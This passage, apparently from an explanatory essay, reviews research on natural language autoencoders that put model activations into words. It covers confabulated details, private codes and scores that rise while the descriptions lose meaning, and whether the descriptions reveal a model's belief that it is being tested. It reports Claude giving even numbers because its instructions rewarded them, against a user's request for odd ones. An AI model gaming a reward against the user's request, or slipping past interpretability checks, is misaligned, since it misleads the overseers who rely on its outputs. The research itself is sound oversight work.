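This is a reconstruction game in which the message is a paragraph of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the reconstruction objective doesn't require the description to be readable, let alone true. To keep it readable, both networks first learn from text summaries written by another language model, and a penalty then discourages the verbaliser from moving too far from this starting point. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE rose. These runs closely resemble the agents that communicated about noise, because the score improved as the messages lost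 their ordinary meaning.

With the additions, training raised the FVE from around 0.3–0.4 to between 0.6 and 0.8. The descriptions also helped researchers find faulty training data. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and its descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

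In another test, Claude was writing a couplet, and the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to be about a mouse, computed how this changed the reconstructed vector, and added the difference to Claude's activation. Claude then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

The descriptions also contain many false details. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were correct more often than claims about specifics. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. However, *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), which repeated the method on three openly available models, reports that false claims became more common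 as reconstruction improved.

### Identifying an activation without describing it correctly

Denamganaï tested a publicly released autoencoder of this kind for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found that its descriptions identify their vectors but barely beat rival descriptions containing one false claim. The reconstructor took the place of a human reader. It turned each candidate description into a vector, and the candidate whose vector was closer to the real activation won.

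The easy rivals were descriptions of other conversations, eight for each of the 40 conversations tested. To make the hard rivals, another language model changed one claim in the original description and almost nothing else, for example replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original's success rate against these averaged 60.2% over 35 conversations, with a 95% interval of 47.1% to 72.8%, which is compatible with guessing. Rivals with two or four changed claims were not clearly easier to reject.

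The distances in the table help explain this. They show how much further the reconstructed vector was from the real activation, on average, when something else replaced the original description.

| Replacement | Increase in error (degrees) |
|---|---|
| same description with one false claim | 0.06 |
| light paraphrase with the same meaning | 1.78 |
| description of another conversation | 23.86 |

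A true description in different words hurt reconstruction more than a false one in nearly the same words. Training on reconstruction barely penalises the verbaliser for writing "copyright" instead of "trademark" if both produce almost the same vector.

Denamganaï had expected another explanation, that the verbaliser and reconstructor had developed a private code which an outside author's wording would disrupt. A control experiment did not support this. When an uninvolved model rewrote the descriptions without changing their meaning, the median damage was only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description, compared with 15.2% when the words were shuffled. Authorship still had a small effect, and one rewrite in twenty did serious damage. The rewriting model also came from the same family as the autoencoder, so their wording may be similar in some ways.

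This single-author draft from October 2026 covers one released autoencoder, and its stand-in for the human reader is a substantial limitation. Denamganaï argues that the reconstructor has an advantage over a person because it trained with the verbaliser and its score uses the real activation. But a person who reads "trademark" can immediately see that the rival version is different. It is harder for them to find out whether "trademark" is correct. The experiment assumes that it is, even though verbalisers often get details wrong. If both versions of a claim were false, neither should win, and such cases would pull the result towards 50%.

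The false claims were also only about the content of the conversation, which anyone could check by reading it. The experiment did not test claims about what a model plans or intends, which matter most for oversight.

### Missing details and private codes

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) examined another released autoencoder for a Qwen2.5-7B model by changing one claim at a time and measuring whether the reconstruction got worse. The reconstructions were good overall, but changing a claim made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims. This figure is a lower bound, because the method missed most instances of a topic known to be in the activation. Paraphrasing did little harm, whereas removing the content words ruined the reconstruction. The general topic therefore seems to account for most of the score, and Dingeto concludes that the activation mostly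 lacks the specific details.

Private codes did appear when Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial stories and marketplace scenes whose true content was known. In all five runs with standard training, the reconstructor came to depend on false claims in the descriptions. To check whether these claims worked as a private code, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not trained with the verbaliser that wrote them. The share of false claims that mattered for reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%, while true claims kept their effect.

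These runs started from correct descriptions, so starting in plain English doesn't guarantee that the words keep their meaning. However, the artificial texts filled slots in fixed templates, which may make it easier to give a word a new use than in free text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their much larger autoencoders. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and this reduction didn't grow during training.

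### When reconstruction improves but the descriptions don't

Denamganaï reports that Zhang and Turner trained two autoencoders that differed only in their starting descriptions. One began with plausible claims and the other with implausible ones. Their final FVEs were nearly the same, at 0.70 and 0.68, but a language model judged 7.6% of the first autoencoder's claims plausible, down from 21% before the reinforcement stage, and only 0.7% of the second's. The reward evidently did little to correct implausible starting descriptions and did not preserve the plausibility of better ones.

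Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tracked several measures of usefulness during training. All improved over the first 100 steps. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less informative about a text's historical period and about how the model had solved mathematics problems. The researchers suggest that such information may contribute too little to reconstruction to be retained in the descriptions.

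Rewarding true claims directly for a short period at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague and hedged. Vague claims are harder to prove false, so the model could also increase this reward without making its descriptions more accurate.

The same study has some of the best evidence that the descriptions carry real information. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to judge an author's age or native language, or a text's historical period. For almost every wording of the question, it answered more accurately from descriptions of its activations than from the text itself. A code that only told activations apart would be unlikely to help with such questions.

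### Could a true-sounding description refer to a proxy?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to recover the activation, and that the description may still be wrong about what the activation does. They apply this argument to one of Anthropic's main findings, that the descriptions can reveal a model's unstated belief that it is being tested.

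Fraser-Taliente and colleagues support this finding by showing that the descriptions mentioned testing more often in evaluations than in real use. When they rewrote the evaluation questions to sound more natural, the descriptions mentioned testing no more often than before, and sometimes less. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would produce the same pattern. The verbaliser could then be writing "the model believes this is a test" when the activation means "this question looks artificial", just as a symbol that seems to mean "ship" could mean water.

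Experiments that edit the descriptions go further, because they change the model's behaviour. In one, the user asked Claude for an odd number but the instructions rewarded even ones, and Claude usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activation to match, Claude gave odd numbers more often. This is good evidence that the activation affects the choice. Šekrst and Geld reply that the activation could represent an instruction or a tendency towards certain answers instead of a belief. Choosing between these readings would require situations in which they predict different behaviour.

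### Where the comparison breaks down

The systems differ in how far anything other than the score restricts what they can learn.

| System | What earns a good score | What restricts the solution | Unintended solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| agents in the same-image game | the receiver picks the target | both agents must use the same code | codes that also work on noise |
| image classifier | the answer matches the label | human labels | position instead of shape |
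| contrastive network | altered versions of a picture get similar vectors | the choice of alterations | colour histograms (suspected) |
| natural language autoencoder | the reconstructed vector is close to the original | starting summaries and a penalty for moving away from them | garbled text, or false wording that helps reconstruction |

The agents have the most freedom because they cooperate, can assign any symbol to any feature, and never have to be understood by anyone else. A classifier has no partner that could adapt to its mistakes during training. Natural language autoencoders are closer to the games because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, but they start with a language in which words such as "trademark" already have meanings. Finding that two agents invented a private code is therefore weak evidence of how often a classifier will use a shortcut.

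An unintended feature may also be real and useful. The symbol for birds on branches was still useful with new categories. Geirhos and colleagues count a feature as a shortcut only if it stops working when conditions change. A classifier that recognises ships partly by water has learned something true about where ships usually are, and this is a fault only if someone will use it on ships out of the water, such as those in dry dock.

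### Are the games evidence about large models?

The argument for treating other learned systems as evidence rests on the reward. If a meaningful and a meaningless solution score equally well, a larger network still earns no extra reward for the meaningful one. Agent size doesn't appear in Ben Zion and colleagues' theorems about optimal codes, and a more capable network may even find unusual solutions that a small one would miss. For natural language autoencoders, the comparison is also more than an analogy, because large language models themselves send and receive the messages. Some early runs produced unreadable messages while scores improved.

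However, when a proxy and the intended concept earn the same reward, the reward doesn't determine which one training finds. Large models start from extensive training on human text or pictures, so the intended concept may be the easiest feature for them to use. Most agents in the games, by contrast, began with random weights and a vocabulary of meaningless symbols. Large models also learn many tasks, and a proxy that works for one may fail in another. Ohmer and colleagues found a small-scale example of this when they combined the game with classification and their agents represented objects better.

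Neither reply is fully reassuring. Prior knowledge can make a meaningful solution more likely at the start, but training on a narrow reward may not preserve it. Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents received ready-made object features from VGG, and the agents' representations still drifted away from those features. In Zhang and Turner's experiment, an autoencoder that started with a large language model's knowledge made fewer plausible claims after further training on a single reward.

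The games are therefore good evidence that agents can score well using an unintended code, and they provide ways to look for one, such as replacing a partner or changing one feature at a time. But they offer little evidence of how common the problem is in large models, which have different starting knowledge, rewards and available proxies. Because of these differences, the small agents' success rate on noise can't be converted into a rate of false descriptions or misclassified ships.
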